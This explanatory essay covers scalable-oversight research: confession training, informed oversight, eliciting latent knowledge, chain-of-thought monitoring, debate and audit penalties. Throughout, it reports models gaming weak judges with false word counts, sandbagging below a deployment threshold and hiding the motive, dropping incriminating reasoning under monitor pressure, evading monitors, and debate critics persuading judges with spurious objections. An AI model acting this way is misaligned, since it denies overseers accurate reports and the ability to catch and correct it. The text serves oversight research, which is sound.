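OpenAI tested this reasoning with a judge it knew the model could fool. The tasks set a required number of words for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. In one task, the sentences of a letter had to alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the count was right. During training, its answers scored better with the weak judge and worse with a stronger one. The same weak judge scored the confessions, but checking an admitted miscount is much easier than finding one. The confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

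OpenAI also ran a wider set of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. OpenAI's wording makes this a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model had broken its instructions in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22 per cent of its violations.

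OpenAI reports that almost all the missed violations came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Confession training can't do much about these, since the agent has no hidden knowledge to reveal. They also matter less for the delegation problem than for ordinary quality control, because the agent can't foresee them.

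A more worrying omission appeared in a later test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model saw a rule that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. Barak and colleagues found that its confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training, although they improved on most others. In most of the missed cases they inspected, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to stay below the limit. They call these cases borderline, but for a principal deciding whether to trust the model, the motive matters more than the admission of wrong answers.

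If the judge gives the same reward to anything it accepts, the argument about the easiest route also holds only when the judge is more likely to catch a false denial than to reject a true admission. It might reject a true admission because it does not follow the explanation. For an obvious cheat, the judge might catch 50 per cent of false denials and reject only 10 per cent of true admissions, so training favours honesty. For a subtle one, it might catch 1 per cent of false denials and reject 5 per cent of true admissions. A denial then succeeds 99 per cent of the time and an admission 95 per cent, so training favours the denial.

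In this example, raising the reward for an admission that the judge can confirm by about 5 per cent would make honesty the better choice again. The designer could safely do this only if the two rewards stay separate, because otherwise the increase would give the agent a reason to cheat so that it could admit it. The increase needed also depends on d and m, which are hard to estimate for cheats that nobody has noticed.

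OpenAI ran these experiments on its own model and calls them a proof of concept that used little computation and data by its standards. The judge does not need to know the right answer, so developers could add confessions to ordinary training tasks, not just to special tests of honesty.

### Letting the principal learn from each explanation

Confessions leave the agent's incentive to cheat in place. *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (Saunders, 2017) proposes a way to remove it over time. The principal scores each output before reading its explanation, but remembers the explanations of earlier outputs. The agent also earns a reward for each explanation that contains something the principal could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

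The first time the agent uses a trick, it earns a high score for the output and a high reward for explaining it. The second time, the principal recognises the trick and gives both low scores. Because training treats each task as a separate episode, the agent has no reason to keep a trick secret for later. If all goes well, it uses up its tricks one by one until good work is the only way left to score well.

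The proposal works only if the principal can use an explanation of one case to judge others. If the agent names the book it copied, the principal can watch for that book, but the agent can copy from a different one next time. Saunders hoped that the principal could generalise, for instance by checking the agent's computation for signs that had accompanied earlier deceptions. To do that, the principal would again need to understand how the agent works.

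He listed other difficulties himself. The agent receives a high reward for each kind of explanation only once, so training has very little to reinforce. The agent may also learn to use a trick well before it learns to explain it, and until then the principal cannot tell that anything is wrong. Some tricks may have no general explanation.

Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* also suggests an experiment in which an agent rewrites data to remove a sensitive fact, such as a person's sex, and a principal checks whether it can still recover the fact. The agent has a conflicting incentive to keep the fact recoverable for itself. The agent's decoder, the network it uses to recover the fact, serves as its explanation, because the principal can run it and see what the agent concealed. The agent can hand over an exact copy of the decoder or a corrupted one, so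 the experiment would measure how honest it chooses to be.

Saunders expected the agent to hide information in this set-up, but reported no results. A commenter on the forum version of the proposal doubted that a copy of the decoder would help the principal much without further advances in making networks understandable. Unlike in most real tasks, the principal in the toy model also knows in advance which fact the agent might be hiding, and can check the decoder's answers against it.

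### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines what happens when the principal has no such check. Its example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. A trained predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to human judges.

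Many of the plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. The predicted footage would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent what happened to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They want to train a reporter, an addition to the predictor that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

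The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases that people can label correctly and hope that its answers stay honest in harder ones. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's information into words. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it for training? |
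|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A perfect fake replaces it | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters differ only in the last row. People can't label those cases, so the training score doesn't favour the honest reporter. If the labels also contain systematic mistakes, the score favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces them.

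Christiano and colleagues then tried to find better training data. They considered having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results, since the operator would know what had happened. But a human simulator could still do well by imitating a person who checks for every trick an operator might think of. They also considered using AI assistants to teach people more about the world, but the predictor might learn some kinds of things much more easily than people can learn them through science. Finally, they considered searching for the most accurate model of the world that a person could use. But the best such model might not contain anything that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", in which case the person could not use it to label the footage.

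They rejected a method as soon as they could describe one plausible case in which it would fail, even an unlikely one, so a rejected method might still work well in practice. They chose this standard because they feared that a method suited to current systems could stop working, with little warning, soon after systems surpassed people.

In 2021, they hoped for significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent result on why it is hard. It proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

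Their argument generalises the table. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and labels every training example correctly but would miss some subtler faults. An agent that reports what it believes about the code and an agent that predicts the engineer's label both score perfectly in training, so a training method that selects only on score may produce either. If the engineer does make mistakes in training, and an agent can learn when they occur, only the agent that predicts the labels gets the best possible score. With 100 such mistakes in 10,000 labels, that agent scores 100 per cent and the agent that reports its beliefs scores 99 per cent.

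The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't establish how likely the dishonest outcome is. Real training favours behaviours that are easier for a network to learn. Translating its own knowledge might be easier for a network than also simulating a person's reasoning, but language models start with enormous practice at predicting what people would write. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution. They also assume that the agent and the principal divide the world into the same variables, which excludes the case that troubled Christiano and colleagues, where the agent's model has no variable for the diamond.

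Confession training faces the same ambiguity. A model that learns to confess everything its judge could have discovered, but nothing more, earns as much reward as a model that confesses everything it knows. The difference would show only in cases the judge cannot assess.

One approach is to examine the network's internals as well as its answers. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a follow-up that aims to separate predictions in which the diamond stays in the vault from predictions in which someone makes it appear to stay. The hope is to detect when the predictor produces the picture of a diamond for an unusual reason. The principal would only have to recognise that the reason differs from the normal one, without understanding it. This is still a research programme, and designers can't yet rely on it as a test.

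### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers call this a chain of thought, and it gives the principal something close to the agent's working notes. The model writes it to solve the task, not to report on itself as it does in a confession. The principal may therefore find things in the chain of thought that it would not have known to ask about. Barak and colleagues list this as an advantage over confessions, which follow a fixed structure. In their early comparison, a monitor given confessions often did worse than one given the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some tests.

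Rewarding models for reasoning that looks honest can destroy the evidence of cheating. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied this effect in March 2025 by using one model to monitor the reasoning of another that was learning to program. The monitor caught a good deal of cheating, because the second model often wrote down its intention to cheat. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the second model eventually learned to cheat without writing about it.

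Simple selection can produce this result. Suppose that in 100 attempts at a hard task, a model succeeds honestly 10 times, cheats and mentions it 20 times, and cheats without mentioning it 5 times. If every apparent success earns a reward, 25 of the 35 rewarded attempts are cheats, and a monitor can detect 20 of them. If attempts that mention cheating earn no reward, only 5 of the 15 rewarded attempts are cheats. Training then favours cheating less than before, but the model mentions none of the cheating that is still rewarded.

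Developers who want to keep the evidence must therefore leave the reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* describes a company policy of avoiding penalties for misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning. Even so, OpenAI discovered that some of its automatic graders had accidentally taken the reasoning into account during the training of models it later released. It corrected the affected rewards and found no clear evidence that the error had made the models harder to monitor. A reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis.

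If the graders can't see the agent's reasoning, what the principal reads in it can't raise or lower the agent's reward, so the evaluation B uses no more information than before. The principal can still use the reasoning to find a faulty task, fix a test that was too easy to cheat, or decide not to release a model. Repeatedly discarding models until one has clean reasoning is also a form of selection, but choosing among a few finished models applies far less pressure than thousands of training steps.

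Reasoning can also become less readable without being penalised. In a discussion of *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a reader noticed that a model's reasoning had begun to drop words such as "the" and "is", apparently to save space.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceptive. The research found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability by much. Another encouraging study, covered in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* in March 2026, found that most models could rarely change their written reasoning on request.

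GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, weakened this case for optimism. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could sandbag undetected and sometimes avoided detection in sabotage tasks. Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that monitorability also decreased in OpenAI's standard evaluations, which don't push the model in this way.

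OpenAI adds that Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is only partly reassuring. METR's worry about falling rates of detected cheating applies here too, because a monitor that relies on written reasoning may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

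The cause of the decline is unsettled. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped Transformers, a design in which a network passes information through the same layers several times before producing any text. The experts it cites mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until no readable reasoning remained. TNW (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, blamed "confused reporting" and said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. In July 2025, about forty researchers, some from OpenAI, had warned that readable reasoning was a fragile source of evidence.

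OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says that it measures monitorability during training as well as before deployment. It has also agreed to let outside organisations examine its models. According to the newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of these organisations, Apollo Research, will test the claim that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards.

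A designer may be able to recover some visibility by using a smaller model and giving it more time to reason. OpenAI found that such a model can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that its behaviour is easier to monitor. This takes extra computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Asking the model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them also helped. These findings predate Astra, so a designer using a newer model should repeat the test on runs in which the model is known to have misbehaved, and count how many can be identified from its reasoning.

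## Splitting the judgement and adding a critic

Even a principal who has all the agent's reasons may not have time to check them. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system whether an old bridge can carry heavier lorries. The system says yes in a report with 1,024 steps, and its conclusion depends on every step being right. One step wrongly assumes a stronger grade of steel than the builders used. The engineer can check each step in ten minutes, but checking them all would take about 170 hours. If she checks 50 at random, she has a 5 per cent chance of finding the error.

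Two methods are meant to make such work easier to judge. Factored evaluation splits the judgement into small questions and gives them to different people. Debate adds a second agent, the critic, and rewards it for convincing the judge that the work is wrong.

### Dividing the judgement into small questions

In factored evaluation, the engineer would look only at the report's conclusion and the two main claims behind it. She would judge whether the conclusion follows from the claims, and two colleagues would decide whether the claims are true. Each colleague would judge their claim the same way, using the two claims behind it. After ten levels, the claims are single steps that someone can check directly. Whoever gets the step about the steel compares it with the original drawings and marks it wrong. The person one level up then rejects the claim that depended on it, and so on until the engineer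 rejects the report.

Nobody has to understand the whole report, but the method doesn't save labour. It takes 1,024 checks of single steps and 1,023 judgements about whether a claim follows from the two behind it. If the checkers wrongly reject one sound step in 100, a flawless report will get about ten false alarms. A majority vote of three people on each step would cut this to about one false alarm in every three reports, if their mistakes are independent. A vote gives less protection against an agent that has learned which false steps look right, because all three people will tend to miss the same ones.

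Ought tried factored evaluation with people in 2019. A judge had to decide which of two answers better described a critic's opinion of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters, which was too little to read the whole review. Two experts had read it. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong one. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge with the same limits had to decide which answer was honest. A line of questioning ended only when a judge chose an answer without asking anything.

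If every judge asks six questions and the questioning goes three levels deep, a single verdict takes 259 judges. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought then had the two experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest to each other, which made the method similar to debate.

Ought reported that it had not yet shown factored evaluation to work reliably. It had expected good ways of dividing questions to emerge as people played, but many of the players' strategies suited only the rules of the game or music reviews. The trials are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to divide a question well than of what a good division could achieve.

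### Rewarding a critic for finding the fault

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training agents on the following game:

1. Two agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A judge reads the debate and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

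In the bridge case, one agent writes the report and the other attacks it. The critic has identified the step about the steel as wrong, so it picks the second half of the report, which contains that step. The author divides that half into two claims, and the critic again picks one. After ten rounds, a single step remains, and the engineer makes one ten-minute check against the drawings instead of 1,024. If the report had no errors, the critic would end up at a sound step and lose.

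Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, an author facing a capable critic does best by writing a sound report. The researchers hoped that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. The developer can then use the trained agent's answers without holding a debate each time.

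In the plagiarism example, a critic would help only if it could detect the copying. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each agent see the other's internal activity from earlier turns, which should make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not always to prove.

They used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to estimate how much a limited judge could learn from debate. Let the judge be a reasonably fast program, H. Alone, it can answer only the questions it can solve itself. If one agent gives it solutions, it can also answer questions whose solutions it can check. If two agents take turns making statements s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on about a task x, the first agent can win whenever

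there is an s₀ such that, for every s₁, there is an s₂ such that … H(x, s₀, s₁, s₂, …) = yes.

In other words, it has an opening statement that it can defend against any reply. Irving and colleagues proved that perfect play can then settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is counting the prime numbers below an enormous limit. The first agent states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the second agent says which. They keep halving the disputed range until one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

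The theorem assumes that both agents have unlimited computing power, play perfectly and cannot fake the evidence they reveal, and that the judge never errs on the simple question at the end. Simulations with random events are also a problem, because a dishonest agent can choose events that each look plausible but together lead to an almost impossible outcome. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and left experiments to test whether people are good enough judges.

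"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment in which two agents saw a picture of a handwritten digit. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels the agents revealed. When it was given six random pixels instead, it identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. When the agents chose the six pixels, it picked the right digit 88.9 per cent of the time. This fell to 74.4 per cent if the dishonest agent did not have to name its digit in advance. An author in a real debate should therefore have to commit to its claims before the critic chooses which to attack.

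### When neither side can find the fault

Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) tested debate on physics problems with people as debaters and judges. They chose judges who reasoned well but got at least one easy physics question wrong. At first, dishonest debaters could evade questions or reinterpret an ambiguous statement, so the researchers wrote new rules against such tricks. But they could not fix another problem. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, even though neither could find the mistake.

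An example from logic shows how. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks another claim A, which as far as anyone knows is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these two assertions imply F, which is false, so they can't both be right. If A is false, the first assertion is wrong, and if A is true, the second is wrong. An honest opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which to attack. The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way, using new claims. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false.

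Suppose the author writes the bridge report this way. The critic knows from experience of similar bridges that this one is too weak, but in each round it can only guess which half contains the false step. It finds the step once in 1,024 debates. In the others, the engineer checks a step, sees that it is correct, and rewards the author.

The engineer can't just reject long arguments, because an honest report may also have many steps and an opponent who insists that one of them must be wrong. A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument is the deceptive kind. The reply was that an expert's suspicion can be hard to justify to a judge, because it may come from having solved many physics problems and sensing that this approach will get messy.

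Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when random checks would be likely to find a flaw. The argument must be short, or it must fail only if many of its steps are wrong. If a fifth of the 1,024 steps would have to be false to overturn the conclusion, 20 random checks would find a false one about 99 per cent of the time. If one false step is enough, the same checks would find it 2 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

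### Making the author challenge the critic's estimates

The author could instead write out the whole argument in a form people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version can be far too long to produce, even when an AI system's own computation is short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different division of labour. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither of them can find a fault in Bob's probabilities, Bob wins.

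In the logic example, Bob gives both assertions a probability of 50 per cent. Alice can say that one of these probabilities is too low, but her trick depended on nobody being able to find the flaw, so she doesn't know which assertion is true either. She will be wrong half the time and gain nothing on average. Her conclusion needs both assertions, and at 50 per cent each they don't support it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for problems Alice can break down in this way, an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using computation comparable to hers. They also prove that an honest Alice can always win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

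A sound version of the bridge report would fail this test. If Bob gives every step a probability of 99 per cent and errors are independent, the chance that all 1,024 are right is about one in 30,000. Even if Alice knows that every step is correct, she can gain very little by proving that one probability should have been 100 per cent. She would do better to support her answer with ten independent load tests, any seven of which would be enough. Even if Bob gives each test only a 95 per cent chance of being right, the conclusion has a probability of 99.9 per cent.

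To avoid approving false arguments, the protocol also rejects some true ones. How many it rejects depends on how common stable arguments are. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable point. For example, if Alice misunderstands the question at the start, ten good tests won't make her answer correct. The institute hopes to show that such accidental mistakes do less harm than deliberate ones.

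Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. They corrected it in the July 2026 version. In an early practical test, Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*) trained language models to play the game on long texts with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

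### Does debate help a weaker judge?

To test debate, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. They can hide a text from the judge, ask about a subject the judge has not studied, or use a less capable model as the judge. These handicaps differ because a debater can show the judge the relevant sentence from a hidden text more easily than it can supply a missing skill.

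The results from 2024 fit this distinction. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues found more mixed results without that difference in information. Both teams, like Michael and colleagues before them, compared debate with consultancy, in which one agent argues for an answer and the judge can question the agent. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than they were with two debaters. In Michael and colleagues' trials with people, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

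Judges could do better with debate than with consultancy and still do no better than they would without any argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' answers before and after debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect.

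| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | 0.028 |
| People, on related subtopics | 51% | 58% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | 0.068 |

Debate helped people, though they were still wrong about two times in five. The second row's p-value of 1.0 provides no statistical evidence that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, although the paper describes it that way. The figures for the two models come from one version of the test and show opposite effects.

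Conflict may confuse a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative procedure in which two agents work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better with the cooperative procedure than with debate, while two groups of stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. The comparison used only one pair of agents.

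A critic also has to notice something that the judge would miss. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer debates may not add much. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that in tests on code, logic and mathematics, a solution and one opening speech from the critic worked as well as a debate with rebuttals.

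Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how the success rate of oversight changes as the gap in strength between overseer and agent grows. They expressed the gap in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players, on which a player 400 points weaker should win about one game in eleven. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises their results from four games: debate, the hidden-role game Mafia, a game about backdoors in code, and wargames. At a given gap, debate had the highest success rate in nested oversight, where each system oversees a somewhat stronger one. But every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger. Smaller gaps make each step more likely to succeed but require more steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all ten succeed only about 60 per cent of the time.

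### Training against a critic

Most of these studies measure how well a judge decides after a debate. A designer who uses the verdict as a reward also needs to know what happens when agents train on it. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that this training made judges more accurate, the first such result after earlier attempts had produced no significant improvement.

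Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied how training against a critic changes the work. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems on its own. In debate, the model wrote solutions in one role, Alice, and criticised them in another, Bob. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was r, the share of votes that accepted the solution, and Bob's was 1 − r. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

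| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall, as in the overoptimisation experiments described earlier. Adding the critic kept accuracy near its peak for many more training steps. In practice, this longer plateau matters more than two extra points of accuracy, because a designer who can't measure true value would not know when to stop training.

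Debate training was also slower. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning could delay reward hacking, so comparing methods at the same number of steps may make debate look better than it is. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the agent learned to fool it sooner, but a rebuttal from Alice offset this. The study that found rebuttals add nothing may have reached a different result because it did not train its debaters against the judge.

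### Critics that fool the judge

A critic rewarded for persuading the judge can exploit the judge's weaknesses just as the author can. In Kenton and colleagues' first runs, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. When that happens, right and wrong solutions both earn almost no reward, so Alice has little to learn from. The researchers therefore limited Bob to 150 words. In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that even then Bob used bold type and capital letters and claimed to have found catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

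They don't require Bob to be honest, because the developer keeps only Alice's solutions. They compare him to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. But they concede that a word limit could also prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake. In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the author's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. A designer should therefore track how often the critic persuades the judge to reject solutions known to be correct, as well as how often it catches wrong ones.

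Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might believe whatever they already wanted to believe, and suggested using several judges, training them, or finding out which questions people can't judge. UK AISI is looking for a protocol that assumes judges are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions. If those mistakes could change the answer, the protocol would report that the answer is uncertain.

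**Collusion.** Two agents might also agree to deceive the judge. They have no reason to within the game, because one agent's gain is the other's loss, and Irving and colleagues point out that this remains true over repeated games. They warn against rewarding both agents for appearing honest, since the agents could then gain by supporting each other's lies. But an agent that already cares about something other than winning might still collude. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this, and recommend starting debate training while the agents are not yet misaligned enough to collude.

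Developers often train one model to be both author and critic, which keeps the two evenly matched but makes the critic likely to miss what the author missed. If two critics each miss 20 per cent of errors independently, they both miss only 4 per cent, but if they have the same blind spots, they both miss 20 per cent. Training can make the errors that author and critic both miss more common, even if the author never notices them. A critic from a different family of models might help, although different developers' models can also share training data.

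### Work that needs judgement at every step

The bridge report can be divided into steps that someone can compare with a drawing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, whose authors include Irving, argues that much research can't be divided this way. It calls a task fuzzy if there are no clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree. Dividing a fuzzy task can produce smaller fuzzy tasks. For example, if the report relies on a corrosion survey of a similar bridge, someone still has to decide how much can be inferred from it about this bridge. The paper accepts that division is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but says it is an open question how often this is true of safety research.

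Putting the answers back together can be just as hard. If ten studies each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same assumption, and it has a 5 per cent chance of being false, that chance rises to at least 5 per cent. The judge could find no fault in any single study and still be far too confident in the conclusion. According to the paper, existing methods of debate and factored evaluation don't handle shared assumptions like this well enough.

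Barnes and Christiano had debaters state how likely each claim was if the earlier ones were true, which captures some connections between claims. Irving and colleagues suggested that one agent could summarise how the evidence fits together and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They thought this would work when the evidence combines in a way as simple as addition, but were unsure about other cases. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes testing such methods on questions that are easy for experts but hard for the judges, so that researchers can check the judges' conclusions against the experts' answers.

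## Audits, penalties and the choice of what to judge

Dividing the work and adding a critic both help the principal judge better. A principal whose understanding stays the same can still change the reward scheme by checking a few outputs thoroughly and penalising the bad ones, mixing real tasks with tests, or scoring a different stage of the work.

### Rare audits and large penalties

In the plagiarism example, an original story scored 0.6, an undetected copy 0.8 and a detected copy 0.1, so the principal had to detect more than 2/7 of the copies. A penalty lowers this threshold. Suppose a detected copy scores −P, and the principal detects a share q of copies. Original work then scores higher on average when

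0.6 > 0.8 × (1 − q) − P × q, which means P > 0.2/q − 0.8.

The detection rate, q, depends on how often the principal audits and how often an audit finds the fault. If the principal audits one story in ten and recognises half the copies it audits, q is 5 per cent and the penalty must exceed 3.2. If q is 0.1 per cent, the penalty must exceed 199.

The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view that a rational offender weighs the gain from misconduct against the probability of detection and the severity of punishment. A principal can therefore audit less if it raises the penalty. Economists who study costly verification also ask which claims are worth paying to check. In Kim Border and Joel Sobel's 1987 model, people who report little wealth face more audits than people who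 report a lot, because people gain by under-reporting their wealth, not by over-reporting it.

An agent that earns a score gains by passing off bad work as excellent. With a penalty of 3.2, the principal needs to detect 5 per cent of the copies that would otherwise score 0.8, but only about 2.6 per cent of those that would score 0.7. Copies that would score below 0.6 need no audits, because original work scores higher.

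Large penalties make false alarms more damaging to the average score for original work. If the principal detects 0.1 per cent of copies but also wrongly condemns 0.05 per cent of original stories, the penalty must exceed 399 to deter copying, and the average score for original work falls to 0.40. If the principal wrongly condemns 0.08 per cent, the penalty must exceed 998, and original work averages about −0.2. An agent that can score zero by handing in nothing will then do so. If the principal condemns original stories as often as copies, no penalty is large enough to deter copying.

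### Can an agent respond to a penalty it has never met?

Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, took the idea to its limit. The principal needs only a method that detects forbidden actions with any probability above zero. The principal makes the penalty inversely proportional to that probability, so that any action the agent knows to be forbidden has a negative expected reward and is worse than doing nothing.

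To catch plagiarism, the principal would draw a few books at random from the library and compare them with the story. If the library holds a million books and the principal reads ten, the chance of drawing the book the agent copied is one in 100,000. The penalty must then exceed about 20,000 to make original work the better choice, and about 80,000 to meet Saunders's stricter condition that copying should average below zero.

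An agent that has not read the whole library can't be sure that its story doesn't resemble some book in it. Saunders saw that the penalty would then distort the agent's choices. It might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because there are so many books on Shakespeare that its work could resemble one by accident. It would also favour work whose faults, if any, would be especially hard to detect.

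He therefore suggested adjusting each penalty to the probability of detecting that fault, so that obvious and obscure faults would carry the same penalty on average. The principal seldom knows this probability and would have to estimate it. In the forum discussion of *Improbable Oversight*, a commenter noticed another odd incentive. An agent that expected a penalty whatever it did might commit the most obvious plagiarism possible, because obvious faults carry smaller penalties. The reply was that doing nothing would still score better, and that obvious plagiarism is much less of a problem than hidden plagiarism.

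The main dispute was whether a penalty could affect the agent if it never occurred during training. The commenter argued that if the chance of drawing the right book is below one in a billion, the principal will never draw it during training, and the agent will turn out exactly as it would have without the penalty. A defender of the proposal replied that a sufficiently intelligent agent could work out how the principal calculates its reward, and would avoid copying even if it had never experienced the penalty. The commenter answered that this assumes the agent already cares about the calculated reward, whereas a reinforcement learner acquires its goals from the rewards it receives, so the penalty has to appear somewhere in training.

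The commenter also gave a rough formula for how many examples a learner needs:

number of examples = Var(R | a) / ε²,

where R is the reward for action a, Var is its variance, and ε is the acceptable error in the learner's estimate of the average. The table applies the formula to copying, with the penalty at its minimum and an acceptable error of 0.1.

| Detection rate | Minimum penalty | Copies the agent must try |
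|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2 | about 80 |
| 0.1% | 199 | about 4,000 |
| One in a billion | 200 million | about 4 billion |

If each copied story has a 0.1 per cent chance of being detected, an agent that copies 1,000 stories in training has a 37 per cent chance of never being penalised. Developers sometimes cap extreme rewards to keep training stable, and a cap would remove most of the penalty when the agent is caught.

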